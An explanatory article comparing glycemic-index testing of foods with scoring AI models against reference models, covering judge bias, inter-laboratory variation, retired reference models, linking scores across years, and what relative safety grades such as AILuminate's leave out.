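Judge Y flags more answers than Judge X, but by the same factor for both models, so dividing the system's flag rate by the reference's removes the difference. Judge Z treats the reference as Judge X does but penalizes a style that only the system uses, so Z flags twice as many of the system's answers as X does. On AILuminate's scale, the system would get Very Good from X and Y but only Good from Z. Similarly, some volunteers in New Zealand responded unusually strongly to rice, which testing them with a glucose drink could not reveal.

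Judges differ in strictness. When *CARE-MH* (2026) replaced the judges of a mental health benchmark with newer GPT and Gemini models, the new judges consistently gave lower scores to the same answers.

### Do AI judges favor their relatives?

A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures favoritism as the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and trusted scores for the same answers.

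In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had different judges compare the same answers. They took a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and used one judge from each family to compare answers to 194 prompts. Each judge compared all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, but each assessed answers from the other model in its family. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

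| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with a judge from that family | Average win rate with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by 6.7 points on average. Comparing only the win rates that one judge gives can hide or exaggerate this bias, because the families' answers differ in quality. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about the same win rate as the other families' answers, but the other judges placed Yi's answers lower than the Yi judge did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a much higher win rate than the rest, but mostly because they were the best of the four.

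Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the judges assigned about twice as much probability per piece to related models' answers as to other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

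The results also give a rough idea of how far two evaluators with the same reference model could disagree. In a third of the other judges' comparisons, the opponent was a relative of the judge, which lowered the win rates in the last column. After adjusting for this, and assuming the preference is equally strong in every family, a judge adds about 5 points to a relative's win rate. If a system deserves a win rate of 50 percent, a judge related to it would give it about 55 percent, while a judge related to the reference model would give it about 45 percent.

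When a judge favors a model related to it, the effect on the ranking depends on whether that model is the reference or one of the tested systems. If it is the reference, every unrelated system loses about the same amount, and the ranking hardly changes. If it is a tested system, only that system's score rises. In a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten, the median gap between neighboring systems was 1.09 points, so a preference of 5 points could move a system several places. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge can matter about as much as the reference, and this kind of preference is one way that can happen.

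Other experiments agree that such preferences exist but not on their size, or even their direction.

- *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the preference after controlling for the quality of the answers. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, two weaker Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families.
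- *UDA* (2025) compared judges on Arena-Hard's prompts. Relative to the other judges, their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38 percent too low to 90 percent too high.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smaller relatives had win rates 3.8 points higher with a Gemma judge and 2.6 points higher with a Llama judge than with the other judges, but 2.8 points lower with a Qwen judge.
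- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen did so, although its answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments.

An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard amount for favoritism, just as nutritionists can't use one conversion factor for everyone. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem either. In the medical experiment, the names accounted for only about 8 percent of the bias, which suggests that judges respond to the text rather than the label.

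### Preferences for length and order

Judges can also disagree if some prefer long answers more than others do. Leaving out the difficulty of the prompt, the length correction by Dubois and colleagues assumes that

strength of preference = (difference in quality) + (judge's taste for length) × (difference in length).

The strength of preference converts to a win rate the same way a difference between two Bradley–Terry strengths does. Suppose a system's answers are exactly as good as the reference's but one unit longer. A judge with a taste for length of 0.8 would give the system a win rate of 69 percent, and a judge with a taste of 0.2 would give it 55 percent. If the evaluators set the length difference to zero, both judges would give it 50 percent.

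The formula has to estimate the judge's preference for longer answers from the data. Some of the system's answers are much longer than the reference's and others are not, so the formula can measure whether the judge favors the system more as the difference in length grows. This works well if the extra length is padding. If the system's answers are longer only when they contain more substance, the formula treats some real quality as an effect of length and corrects too much. It also doesn't correct for other preferences, such as one for the wording of models related to the judge.

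In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, answer order had a much larger effect than model family. The judges picked the answer they saw first 78 percent of the time, and they changed their verdict in 55 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. The Gemma judge changed its verdict in 79 percent of pairs. Chance can't explain this, because a judge choosing at random would change its verdict in only half of the pairs.

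Evaluators usually show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This is fair to both models, but it pulls the win rate toward 50 percent. Suppose a system has the better answer on 70 percent of prompts. A judge unaffected by order would give it a win rate of 70 percent. A judge that chooses by position on 80 percent of prompts would produce ties on those, and the win rate would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50, or 54 percent. The scores would differ by 16 points even though both judges used the same reference and would agree on which answer is better when order didn't affect them.

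### Judges that see differences more or less sharply

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, turned this kind of difference into a formula. They added one number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sharpness × (A's strength − B's strength))).

If a system is 1 unit stronger than the reference, a judge with a sharpness of 2 prefers it 88 percent of the time, and one with a sharpness of 0.5 prefers it 62 percent of the time. A judge with a sharpness of 0 is guessing. A computer estimates the systems' strengths and the judges' sharpness together from the verdicts, without needing to know the correct answers, and gives sharper judges more weight.

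The researchers tried this on 20 models from Chatbot Arena with 10 AI judges. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, which fits its reputation at the time, but its lead over Claude v1 (0.728 to 0.725) was far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In simulations, when all judges counted equally, the confidence intervals shrank around wrong values as data accumulated, so they contained the true strength less and less often.

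The formula can't represent a dislike of one system's style, such as Z's. Sharpness scales all of a judge's differences between systems by the same factor, whereas the dislike shifts only one system's results. If most of the judges share the dislike, the calculation will treat it as lower quality in that system.

### Do people agree with one another?

Evaluators usually check AI judges against people, but people disagree too. Awuni and colleagues asked three language researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, then excluded one researcher under quality rules set beforehand. The other two gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) on 66.5 percent of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 35 percent by chance, given how often each verdict came up. On the pairs where they agreed, which were presumably clearer, the AI judges gave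 the same verdict 57.1 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common verdict would have matched the researchers on 42.1 percent of those pairs.

A network of government AI institutes found similar problems when it tested the safety of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). One AI judge and human reviewers from the participating institutes evaluated the answers. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on less than 5 percent in four other languages.

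The Japanese institute published enough detail to show how such disagreement affects a relative score. Its reviewers and the AI judge both assessed 400 Japanese answers from each model to prompts from AILuminate. The ratios below treat Model 2 as the reference, which the institute did not do.

| | Unacceptable answers, Model 1 | Unacceptable answers, Model 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 81 | 30 | 2.7 |
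| AI judge | 41 | 11 | 3.7 |

The AI judge was much more lenient than the reviewers, but most of that leniency cancels out in the ratio of Model 1's unacceptable answers to Model 2's. The ratio still rises, because the judge missed 49 percent of Model 1's unacceptable answers and 63 percent of Model 2's, and Model 1's grade would fall from Fair to Poor. With so few failures, the difference between the two miss rates could be chance. AILuminate uses other judges and gives error bands for its scores. The reviewers could also see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have made them agree with it more.

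Some disagreements between reviewers came from the standard they were applying. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one of them changed their verdict on a second reading. French and English reviewers reached opposite verdicts on answers with similar content because they differed on how much detail made instructions usable. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers, who worked in Canada, noted that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested anything illegal.

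Disagreement was greater when the network tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Reviewers had to follow everything the agent did, not just read an answer. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. In Farsi, the second judge was mostly too lenient about fraud and slightly more often too strict about leaks of sensitive information. Such a judge can behave like Judge Z without being biased against any particular model. It will score a system too high if the system tends to assist fraud, and too low if it merely handles private data awkwardly.

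### Rankings can agree when verdicts don't

Judges that often disagree about individual answers may still rank models in nearly the same order, because errors that affect all models alike tend to average out. Gao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy at picking the better answer doesn't always predict how well it ranks models.

Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, tested AI judges on questions that have correct answers. Five judges compared pairs of answers on five benchmarks, including graduate-level science and school mathematics, and the researchers used these comparisons to fit Bradley–Terry ratings for 10 to 27 models. They then ranked the same models by the share of questions each answered correctly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was above 0.79 on every benchmark, so at most about 10 percent of model pairs were ordered differently. Correcting for style and for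 the judges' preference for their own answers changed the rankings little.

Comparing answers also helped weak judges. On a benchmark of short factual questions, a weak judge's ranking had 38 percent of pairs in the wrong order when the judge marked each answer as right or wrong, and 20 percent when it compared answers instead.

In about 60 percent of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and judges then relied on superficial features. In those cases, repetitive text could lower the probability of preferring an answer from 81 to 29 percent, but it had no such effect when only one answer was correct. This suggests that judges' tastes matter most when the options are similar in quality, as with two good short stories or two nearly equal models. The rankings also came from many pairings rather than comparisons with a single reference, so they don't show how reliable a judge's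 win rates against one model would be.

### When several organizations test one system

Even with the same judge and reference, organizations have to choose the prompts, software and settings for a test. The network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its joint exercises are much smaller than the food trial with 28 laboratories. They show what makes results differ, but they can't show how far relative scores would vary between organizations because they didn't score systems against a reference model.

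In late 2024, institutes in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics and reading comprehension. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results.

| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after corrections | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
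| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

For mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After comparing their code and records, they traced the differences in their scores to how the software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model reason. The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two used basic instructions that didn't ask for it.

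The model's failure rate in mathematics was 10.1 percent in Singapore and 3.6 percent in the United States, a difference of 6.5 points. If an evaluator had used the Singapore result for the system and the United States result for the reference, the same model would have appeared to fail 2.8 times as often as itself. A shared reference helps only if each organization tests the reference in the same way as the system. GI laboratories do this by giving every volunteer both the food and glucose.

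Testing both models in the same way is still not enough if a setting affects them differently. In the network's third exercise, three members tested two models on computer security puzzles. The results were published in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members started from common settings, and each then varied some of them. Seah and colleagues report that removing one tool or changing the prompt had no significant effect on success in the combined analysis, and that doubling the limit on how much text a model could process added almost no successes.

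Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did affect scores. When it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of puzzles fell by 39 percent. Model F's score changed much less, possibly because other settings limited how far its output could vary. Two organizations that used Model F as the reference for Model E could therefore get quite different relative scores if they chose different temperatures.

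Faults in the test environment also differed between models. A search of the records found signs of missing files, failed connections or similar problems in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around many of these problems, so a faulty environment can widen the gap between a strong system and a weak reference.

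The software around an agent, which decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops, can change scores further. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of a set of programming tasks with a standard setup and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own Claude Code. On another set, changing only this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Because the size of the effect differed between the two models, using one of them as the reference would not fully cancel it.

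The same AI system can score differently each time it takes the same test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one agent test of 95 tasks 23 times with the same configuration, and the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Their standard deviation was 5.4 points, slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if every task were an independent toss of a weighted coin. The agent acted differently from run to run, and the judge wrote new grading criteria for each task every time. By the calculation used earlier for foods, two such runs could differ by about 15 points through chance alone. Comparing the system with a reference model would not cancel this variation, because the reference model's score would vary independently.

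## Can AI scores be compared across years when the reference model changes?

Evaluators can compare AI scores from different years only if something connects the two scales, such as a model they tested on both. The judge must also stay the same, or a new judge must rescore the old answers. Food laboratories can compare results across years more easily because glucose is the same chemical today as it was in 1981. No reference model has stayed in use that long. Companies retire reference models and judges, and newer models soon beat the old reference on nearly every prompt.

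### The reference model disappears

AlpacaEval started in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference model and GPT-4 as the judge. On January 3, 2024, the day before OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, AlpacaEval's developers replaced both with GPT-4 Turbo. According to its documentation, they wanted a harder benchmark that better reflected the state of the art, and the new judge cost about half as much.

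Arena-Hard changed even more. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* describes version 0.1, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Version 2.0 came out in spring 2025, according to the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, with a new reference, new judges and new prompts. A model's scores on the two versions therefore can't be compared.

| Benchmark | Reference model | Judge | Availability in December 2026 |
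|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (2023) | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Reference withdrawn in January 2024 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (2024) | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo | Both withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (2025) | o3 Mini (500 main prompts) | GPT-4.1, among others | GPT-4.1 reportedly ends in January 2027 |

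OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 26, 2026, as the shutdown date for both GPT-4 versions, with six months' notice. The date for GPT-4.1 is less certain because it comes from the title of a user's post on OpenAI's community forum.

A benchmark can keep working for a while after its reference model is retired. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard keep the reference's answers in a file, so evaluators can still compare a 2026 model with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote years earlier. But they can't add prompts or check how the reference would have done with other settings, because the retired model is no longer available.

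Changing the reference model's settings can make scores incomparable even when the model stays the same. AlpacaEval grew out of an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, which also used text-davinci-003 as the reference but cut off answers at 300 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and generated new reference answers. Its documentation warns that results from the two projects aren't comparable, even on prompts that didn't change.

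Open-weight reference models are less likely to become unavailable. AILuminate's two reference models are small enough for many organizations to download and keep, so a laboratory could run them on new prompts in 2030 if it also kept the software and settings.

### The judge is replaced

Losing the judge disrupts comparisons more than losing the reference model, because a benchmark can reuse the reference's stored answers but needs a working judge to score each new system. In September 2026, the documentation of the testing software EvalScope still listed the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge for AlpacaEval, six months after OpenAI had shut that model down. Anyone who runs the test now has to choose another judge, and the result will still look like an AlpacaEval score.

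Sometimes a service replaces the model without the evaluator doing anything. Microsoft planned to upgrade this version of GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o on its cloud service from March 2025. The automation company Make told customers that requests to several retired OpenAI models would go to GPT-4.1, and that the old name might still appear in the menu. An evaluator using a service like that could record GPT-4 Turbo as the judge when GPT-4.1 had produced the verdicts.

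Changing how the judge's preference is recorded also changes the score, even if the preference stays the same. The original AlpacaEval recorded a win or a loss for each prompt, while version 2.0 records the probability that the judge prefers the system's answer. If that probability were 0.6 on every prompt, the old method would give the system a win rate of 100 percent and the new one 60 percent.

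The remedy is to rescore the old answers with the new judge. This is possible for AlpacaEval because its developers stored the answers of many tested models as well as the reference's. Similarly, when Arena, the company that runs what used to be Chatbot Arena, changed how it scores conversations with AI models, its *Leaderboard Changelog* promised to publish the earlier scores recalculated with the new method. Without such a recalculation, readers couldn't tell whether a model's score dropped because of the new judge or because of stronger competitors.

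### New models outgrow the reference

Even if the reference and the judge stay available, win rates become saturated as nearly every new model beats the reference. When a judge gives simple wins and losses, the standard error of a win rate p (written as a fraction) over n prompts is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

| Win rate | Losses in 500 prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 1.8 points |
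| 98% | 10 | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 5 | 0.4 points |

Standard errors shrink as scores approach 100 percent, but the possible differences between scores shrink faster. The difference between 98 and 99 percent has a standard error of √(0.63² + 0.44²), or 0.77 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 1.5 points in either direction, which is larger than the 1-point gap. An evaluator would need about 2,300 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size.

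This calculation treats the two results as independent, although both models answer the same prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison is more sensitive, but it still doesn't support the ranking. In the best case, the other model also lost all five prompts that the better model lost. The models' results then differ on only five prompts, and the better model wins all five. Five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side 1 time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, so even this result would miss the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

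The small gap may also understate the difference between the systems, because a percentage point near the top of the scale reflects a much larger difference than one in the middle. A system that beats the reference model 98 percent of the time has odds of 49 to 1, and one that beats it 99 percent of the time has odds of 99 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second system would beat the first with odds of 99 to 49, or 67 percent of the time. If their win rates against the reference were 50 and 51 percent, the second would beat the first only 51 percent of the time.

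Scores on the original AlpacaEval had nearly reached the top of its scale. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3 percent against text-davinci-003, with a standard error of 0.7, which left less than 5 points for better models. Recording how clearly a model wins leaves more room. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1 with several steps in between, and the best of them, o1-mini, averages only 0.79 against the old GPT-4.

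Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts evaluators need to tell two models apart, counting only the informative ones, where the two get different verdicts. If one model does better on 55 percent of these, evaluators need 617 of them for an 80 percent chance of detecting its lead with a one-sided test. The total is

prompts needed = 617 ÷ (share of prompts that are informative).

The total is about 1,010 with o3 Mini as the reference and about 1,370 with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts. If progress lowered the share to 10 percent, the total would be 6,170. A reference model that was a good choice in 2025 can therefore become a bad one as other models improve.

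### What happens to a grade of "Good"?

AILuminate's grades depend on a reference that its developers expect to change. Ghosh and colleagues write that the reference will probably improve over time, raising the safety standard for other systems. MLCommons doesn't appear to have recalculated it yet. In June 2026, it still described the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the original grade bands and no announcement of a new reference. Version 1.1 added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

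Keeping the reference fixed makes results from different years easier to compare, but it conflicts with the definition of the grade. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines "Good" as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art", and elsewhere as the minimum acceptable level. The models in the English results all date from 2024. A chatbot that earned a "Good" against that reference today would be about as safe as a good small model of 2024, which may not be competitive now.

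Recalculating the reference would fix the definition but change the grades. An MLCommons result report puts the cutoffs for violent crimes at 12.4, 37.1 and 74.1 percent violating answers. These are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference's rate, so that rate must have been 24.7 percent. If better small models brought it down to 5 percent, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5, 7.5 and 15 percent.

| | Reference at 24.7% | Reference at 5% |
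|---|---|---|
| Very Good | up to 12.4% | up to 2.5% |
| Good | up to 37.1% | up to 7.5% |
| Fair | up to 74.1% | up to 15% |
| Grade of a system at 10% | Very Good | Fair |

The system in the last row has not become any more dangerous.

One new model could be enough to cause a shift. In the English results, MLCommons grades Gemma 2 9b as Very Good, so this small open-weight model had at most half as many violations as the reference. It also qualifies as a reference model itself. Since the worse of the two best small models sets the reference, the scale must depend on the runner-up. If a developer released a second small model as safe as Gemma, the reference's violation rate would fall by at least half, and Gemma would drop to Good. As small models join the list, the overall reference can only get stricter, so an unchanged system's overall grade can stay the same or fall, but not rise. (A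 hazard grade could move either way, because the new pair might be safer overall but worse on one hazard.)

The bands can change too. In version 0.5, the 2024 trial, MLCommons put systems in the worst category at 4 times the reference's risk. Version 1.0 lowered the threshold to 3 times, so a system at 3.5 times would have avoided the worst category in the trial but would now be rated Poor.

MLCommons forbids comparing scores across versions of its benchmark. According to Ghosh and colleagues, developers who publish a result must give the version number and declare that results from retired versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making." They may still run a retired version for internal work, or for a scientific paper that also reports results from the newest version. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* add that people may compare official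 results only within the same version and language, and must state the date they looked up a grade.

These rules protect buyers from outdated grades, but they also mean that nobody can use the grades to find out whether chatbots have become safer. The underlying violation rates could answer that question if MLCommons kept the prompts and the judge the same. Converting a relative score would then take one multiplication, as with foods tested against white bread:

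new relative score = old relative score × (old reference's rate) ÷ (new reference's rate).

For the system in the table, that is 0.405 × 24.7 ÷ 5, or 2.0.

### Linking win rates

Linking means putting scores taken against different references on one scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates can be linked by multiplying their odds, rather than the rates themselves. If A beats B on 80 percent of prompts and B beats C on 80 percent, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent of the time. Statisticians say that log-odds add, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms.

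To convert a model's score to a new reference, the evaluator divides the model's odds of beating the old reference by the new reference's odds of beating it. For example, if the model beats the old reference on 90 percent of prompts (odds of 9) and the new reference beats it on 75 percent (odds of 3), the model should beat the new reference with odds of 9/3 = 3, or 75 percent of the time. A single comparison between the two references is enough to convert an entire leaderboard. AlpacaEval's documentation notes that its length-correction formula can predict win rates against other references in much the same way.

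The original AlpacaEval results show how precise such a prediction is. GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 with odds of 20.3 to 1, and Anthropic's Claude beat it with odds of 7.6 to 1. The predicted odds of GPT-4 beating Claude are therefore about 2.7 to 1, which is a win rate of 73 percent. Given the standard errors of the two win rates, the 95 percent range is roughly 65 to 79 percent. The range is wide, even with 805 prompts per model, because both models scored close to the top of the scale.

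Xu and colleagues checked a prediction of this kind against a real comparison. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. A win rate of 0.50 is odds of 1, and multiplying GPT-4o's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so GPT-4 Turbo's predicted win rate against Claude 3 Opus was also 0.68. Its actual win rate was 0.72.

An error of 4 points is small, and with 805 prompts it could be partly chance. If the verdicts were simple wins and losses and the three results were independent, a deviation this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Xu and colleagues also picked the example to illustrate a violation, so it isn't typical. But all three models were from the same period and similar in strength, whereas a link between models several years apart has to span a much larger gap.

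The formula can fail over large distances because prompts differ in how well they separate models. Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts are so easy that all models do equally well, and that on the other half A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 99 percent of the time. Both overall win rates are 74.5 percent, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 90 percent of the time. But A still wins only 50 percent of the time on the easy half, so its real win rate against C is about 75 percent. This error occurs even though the judging is consistent and each half of the benchmark fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Linking the halves separately would give the right answer, which is a good reason to keep the verdict on every prompt and not just the final score.

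### How errors build up along a chain

A benchmark that replaces its reference every year needs one link per year. The table assumes that each new reference beats the previous one on 80 percent of 500 prompts. It gives the lead in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The last column shows what would happen if every link were also off by 33 points in the same direction, the size of the deviation Xu and colleagues observed.

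| Links | Predicted lead | Predicted win rate | Margin from chance (95%) | Error if every link is off by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 80% | ±38 | 33 |
| 2 | 482 | 94% | ±54 | 66 |
| 4 | 963 | 99.6% | ±76 | 132 |
| 8 | 1,927 | 99.998% | ±108 | 264 |

Chance errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of links. Consistent errors, which all go in the same direction, add up in full. The two totals are about equal after one link, but after eight links the consistent error is more than twice the margin of error from chance. Using more prompts would shrink that margin but not the consistent error, so a score from a long chain can have a small margin of error and still be wrong.

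As long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, the chain of four links gives a steadier estimate of the newest model's lead over the oldest than a direct comparison would, because none of its comparisons is close to saturation. In a direct comparison, a model with a 99.6 percent win rate loses only about 2 of 500 prompts. If it happened to lose 1, its estimated lead would be 1,079 points, and if it lost 3, the estimate would be 888.

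Xu and colleagues propose getting short, informative links by comparing a new model with a few opponents near its level. Their method chooses each opponent based on the results so far, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes 5 opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings are nearly as good as those from a full tournament. With the correction for length, the full tournament had a Kendall's tau of 0.863 with the human ranking, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval's single reference. This means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order from the human ranking, instead of 17.

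### Borrowing a method from school exams

Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for decades. They can't reuse last year's exam, because students would know the questions, but they want a score to mean the same thing each year. They usually solve this with common-item equating, in which two exams share some questions.

Suppose that students average 60 percent on the 2025 exam and 66 percent on the 2026 exam. The students may have improved, the exam may have become easier, or both. If the two groups each average 50 percent on the questions that appear on both exams, they are probably equally able, and the new exam is about 6 points easier. A 66 in 2026 is then equivalent to a 60 in 2025. If the 2026 group had done better on the shared questions, part of the rise would reflect real improvement.

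A more exact version uses a formula that is nearly the same as the Bradley–Terry model, with a student competing against a question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(student's ability − question's difficulty))).

The exam board fits this formula to each year's results separately, and each fit has its own arbitrary zero. If the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, adding 0.5 to every value on the new scale aligns the two scales. This works only if the shared questions are as hard as before. If they leaked, the new students would look better than they are.

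AI evaluators can link two tests by running the same saved models on both. This works better than giving the same students two exams, because students learn between exams and saved models don't change. Leaks are a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for exam boards, though, because developers may train new models on text that includes old test questions.

Chatbot Arena links models through votes. Voters compare new models with older ones, which were compared with still older ones, and the Bradley–Terry model puts them all on one scale. Some links are much weaker than others. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the rating of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a margin of about ±6 points, while an earlier preview of the same model has a margin of ±16, presumably because it received fewer votes. These margins account for chance but not for changes in the voters or their prompts. After a company withdraws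 a model, nobody can collect new votes on it, so its place on the scale depends on what people asked and liked while it was available.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the exam method to benchmarks. Epoch AI treats each benchmark like a question with its own difficulty, and adds a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))).

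A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever results exist, so not every model needs a score on every benchmark. For example, if two benchmarks had difficulties of 120 and 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 110 would score 27 percent on the easier one and less than 1 percent on the harder one. A model at 140 would score 88 percent and 12 percent, and one at 170 would score over 99 percent and 73 percent. The easier benchmark can't measure the strongest model well and the harder one can't measure the weakest, but the middle model has useful scores on both, which links the two benchmarks on one scale.

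Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the index's scale, but they matter much less than the reference model does in a win rate. Choosing two other models would change the scores but not the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. New systems don't have to be compared head-to-head with GPT-5, so the index can still be used after GPT-5 is gone.

The index depends on the overlap between old and new results, and on the assumption that one number can describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else gets a capability score somewhere in between, and that score will shift if Epoch AI adds more mathematics benchmarks.

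## What does a score against a reference leave out?

A score against a reference doesn't show the absolute size of the result, how much of a food people eat or how much they use an AI system, or what side effects occur. It also doesn't show whether a better score leads to better health or safer AI. Food researchers and AI evaluators fill some of these gaps with extra measurements.

### The actual level

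A food can have nearly the same GI in two groups of people even though it raises blood glucose much more in one of them, as Venn and colleagues found with sucrose. But someone with diabetes who has to keep blood glucose within a safe range needs to know the actual rise.

AILuminate's grades have the same gap. Suppose the reference model gives violating answers to 6 percent of the 12,000 prompts, or 720. A system that gives 360 violating answers has a relative score of 0.5 and earns a Very Good, even though 360 is 30 times the 12 that the absolute goal allows. Real rates can be higher than 6 percent. Under the published cutoffs for violent crimes, a system could give violating answers to about one in eight prompts, by the judge's count, and still earn a Very Good for that hazard.

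There is still a good case for relative grades, because they separate the better systems from the worse ones and show developers what is already achievable. If every chatbot on the market had a violation rate between 1 and 10 percent, they would all fail an absolute limit of 0.1 percent, and the results wouldn't help buyers choose. Relative grades are also easy to read. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single grade that nontechnical people could use for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy, release or permit a system.

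Those decisions don't all require the same information, though. A company that will buy one of five chatbots only has to know which is safest. A hospital that might not use a chatbot at all also has to know whether the safest one is safe enough, which a relative grade doesn't show. MLCommons tells readers that a good grade means a system is relatively safe, not free of risk, and that they shouldn't rely on the benchmark alone.

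### The amount

A GI test compares portions with equal amounts of carbohydrate, but people eat unequal ones. Researchers at Harvard therefore introduced the glycemic load in 1997:

glycemic load = GI × (grams of available carbohydrate eaten) ÷ 100.

One slice of the white bread from the 2019 study, with a GI of 68 and about 15 g of carbohydrate, has a load of 10. A portion of the plain biscuits containing 60 g of carbohydrate, with a GI of 47, has a load of 28. By convention, a load of 10 or less is low and one of 20 or more is high, so the biscuits have a high load despite their low GI.

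For an AI system, the amount is how often people send it prompts that could lead to a harmful answer:

expected failures = (number of such prompts) × (violation rate).

If the reference model receives 1 million of these prompts and fails on 6 percent, it produces 60,000 violating answers. A system that fails half as often but receives 10 million produces 300,000, or five times as many. To produce no more than the reference model, the second system would need a relative score of 0.1 or lower.

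Whether the extra use increases total failures depends on what people would have done otherwise. It prevents 300,000 failures if those 10 million prompts would have gone to the reference model, but adds 300,000 if people would not have asked an AI system at all. Similarly, biscuits affect blood glucose differently when they replace white bread than when people eat them between meals.

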